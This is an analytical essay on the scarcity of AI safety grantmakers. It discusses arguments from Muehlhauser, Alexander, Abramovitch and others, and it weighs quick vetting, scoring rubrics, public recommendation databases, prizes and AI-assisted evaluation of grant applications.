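In March 2026, Hazell estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, but spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and others in related jobs raised the total to perhaps 70 to 90. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell had regularly seen the organisation reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

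Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) in May to recruit more grantmakers. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Even the lower figure is about $650,000 per working week. If the organisation hired one person fewer, he expected the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

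These figures don't measure how much good the grants did. If the $30 million would otherwise be granted a year later, the new employee's counterfactual effect is the benefit of spending it sooner, plus any improvement in the choice of projects. That effect could still be very large if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

Many readers doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. Coefficient Giving received over 1,500 applications for grantmaking and similar jobs and advanced only a fraction of them. Muehlhauser explained that the organization often ends a hiring round with too few people above its bar, and that managers have little time to train anyone who falls below it. Commenters replied that it could hire more managers or accept slightly weaker candidates rather than leave millions of dollars unspent.

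### Alexander's question about quick vetting

Scott Alexander objected that he could name five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He asked why, if money was going unspent for lack of grantmakers, funders didn't give it to them.

Alexander also had in mind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he sometimes serves as a recommender. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him as one. The fund's recommenders investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars, partly on the common-sense ground that an organisation seems good and needs money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

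Muehlhauser gave several reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving likes might still need money:

- It may want more of its money from other funders, which is harder to find.
- It may be able to do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and the staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
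- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal.

Alexander's information might also be out of date, since news of a large new grant can take time to spread. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five.

Muehlhauser added that private information made him doubt some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices. He also expected the new employees on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and starting organisations, not answering applications.

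This explains how both funders could be acting sensibly. An extra $10 million for a well-known organisation may be a safe and fairly good use of money, while a new organisation that fills a serious gap might do several times as much good per dollar. But only the remark about private information could have much to do with harm, because the rest of the answer is about money and time.

Quick vetting also isn't necessarily harmful just because careful vetting is better. Suppose a quick evaluator accepts 80% of the good projects in the example pool, as the usual evaluator does, but 50% of the others instead of 30%.

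| Harm done by each harmful project | Total value with the usual evaluator | Total value with the quick evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +115 | +85 |
| 12 | +52 | −20 |
| 20 | −20 | −140 |

If each harmful project does 5 units of harm, the quick evaluator does less good than the usual one, but still a lot. Only between about 11 and 18 units of harm per harmful project does quick vetting do net harm while the usual vetting does net good. Above that range, both funders would do better to keep the money unless they found better evaluators. Someone who thinks the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop would therefore have to show that its bad grants do a great deal of damage, or that Tallinn has something better to do with the money.

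A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving could tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. This would let the two funders share their reasons as well as their verdicts with little effort.

### How many grantmakers are enough?

Marcus Abramovitch, who has been a Manifund regrantor, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and took Hazell's estimate to be about 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker is responsible for fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments, so they need no grants, and renewing an established group's funding should be quick.

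A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in AI safety if they had funding. Starting organisations and helping existing ones expand, plan and hire both take a lot of time. Another commenter noted that many grants go to individuals for short periods, which means more work for each person funded. Abramovitch was unconvinced. He thought that if there is plenty of money but few good projects, some grantmakers should do the projects themselves.

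The two sides' figures are hard to reconcile unless the field grows quickly. If each worker costs $200,000 a year, $30 million pays for 150 people. Fifty grantmakers who each moved that much would pay for 7,500 people, more than five times Abramovitch's count. Some of the money will go to computing power and other expenses, and not every grantmaker moves $30 million, but Muehlhauser's argument depends on finding many people who aren't yet in the field.

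Aaron Scher thought the field had lots of money but not many strong applicants, so the value of new grantmakers depended mainly on whether they could create good projects. He had not seen evidence that they could. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far but gave no figures. Scher also noted that if strong applicants were plentiful, funders could manage with fewer grantmakers and a lower bar, though they might then need more people to avoid funding harmful projects.

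That exception deserves more attention than it got, because the ratio of workers to grantmakers doesn't measure how often projects are dangerous. One grantmaker for every 28 workers may be more supervision than the field needs if nearly all projects are harmless. But if a few could do enormous damage, a grantmaker who spends a month investigating one of them and then refuses to fund it may have used that month very productively.

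### Written scoring rules

Other critics think funders judge projects wrongly, however many grantmakers they have. In 2025 the head of a small advocacy group in Washington, which had closed for lack of money, published several rejection letters from AI safety funders. None of the letters included a score or a measurable target. Open Philanthropy had liked the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and the critic could not tell how it had judged these.

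The critic had helped run competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties. For example, a housing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored whatever was hard to measure, and the organisers published the results. The critic wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, but with the freedom to overrule the score if they explained why.

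The critic also accused the funders of favouring research over advocacy. By the critic's count, American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and the funders' teams had about four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate. Grantmakers without political experience might find a research proposal easier to appreciate and might know the researchers socially.

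In reply, one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any working fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. The critic, however, could point to foundations that publish scoring rules. Another manager had once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. A grantmaker worried that if funders counted meetings with politicians, advocates would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Open Philanthropy told the group that it had an especially high bar for lobbying organisations because their less favourable tax treatment makes donations for them scarce.

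The critic clearly had a stake in the matter, but a rejected applicant can't learn much from a letter without reasons, and outsiders can't correct priorities that nobody has written down. The funders did have some structure, though. Open Philanthropy published its general criteria for governance grants, and its investigators used an internal template.

Whether a rubric catches harmful projects depends on what it scores. A campaign that turned politicians against AI regulation could still earn full marks for meetings, press coverage and draft laws. The rubric would need a separate item for what happens if the project succeeds, and experts might disagree about that item even if they agreed on all the others. The critic also argued that funders get too little feedback from AI governance to learn which of their methods work. This is probably true, but it would be just as hard to tell whether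 a rubric worked.

### New ways to vet more money

An easy response to the shortage is to investigate less. One reader asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring. Hazell replied that funders in the field already seemed less demanding than a year earlier, though this was only a personal impression. Coefficient Giving also closed its open call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could spend more time creating organisations. Lighter reviews are riskiest for new projects, whose dangers may still be unknown.

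Funders can also share their recommendations with other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was willing to fund. Donors who use it don't have to start vetting from scratch, but they inherit the fund's preference for projects that a single person loves. A donor worried about harm would also want to know what the other recommenders thought.

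A more ambitious project is grantmaking.ai, a public database of organisations and people who need money for AI safety work. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), reviewers will publish their favourite projects with reasons, and other people can comment. A new donor could look for projects that several trusted people recommend. The team, led by Matt Brooks, opened a trial round in June 2026 with $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It wanted to decide within weeks, publish all applications and reviews, and eventually give away about $1 million a month.

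When a reader asked about the dangers, the team acknowledged that low-quality reviews could make harmful projects more likely to get money. It also mentioned popularity contests and the harm public criticism could do to people. It thought these risks were manageable, but had not yet decided how to handle negative comments. It might have an AI system check them, or show them only to verified funders.

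That decision matters because recommendations are hard to interpret without knowing who reviewed a project and chose not to recommend it. Suppose a project has three recommendations, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of wrongly liking a harmful project. If only three people reviewed it, a harmful project would have had less than a 3% chance of winning over all three, so the recommendations are strong evidence in its favour. If ten people reviewed it, a harmful project would have had a 62% chance of winning over at least three. The database could help donors by showing how many reviewers had seen each project, even if it kept their criticisms private.

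Some people would rather avoid the shortage by offering prizes for results. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams spent over $100 million trying to win it, without anyone having to decide in advance which team deserved a grant. But like an impact market, a prize for AI safety would not charge anyone for harm, so the organisers would have to choose a goal that teams couldn't reach by doing something dangerous.

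Finally, AI models could do some of the vetting. The grantmaking.ai team expects them to sort applications, update profiles, match projects with donors and eventually help evaluate the projects. One commenter on the team's plans already runs a small experiment in which AI agents choose and fund humanitarian campaigns, though not AI safety projects.

The nearest thing to a test in AI safety is a very informal one by Manifund, which asked Claude to rank Manifund's past grants and thought it did a pretty good job. Six of Claude's top eight choices went into Manifund's own list of successes, but the staff had already seen Claude's ranking when they made the list. Claude was also judging the grants after some of the projects had become well known, which is much easier than judging an application. The list doesn't include any grants that did harm, so it can't show whether Claude would recognise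 one.

A better test would give a model old applications, including some for projects that experts now consider harmful, without revealing what happened later. The projects would have to be ones that weren't in its training data, which rules out most of the famous ones. Even if a model passed, donors would still need other evaluators. If hundreds of new donors all asked the same model for advice, a harmful project that it misjudged could get money from all of them.
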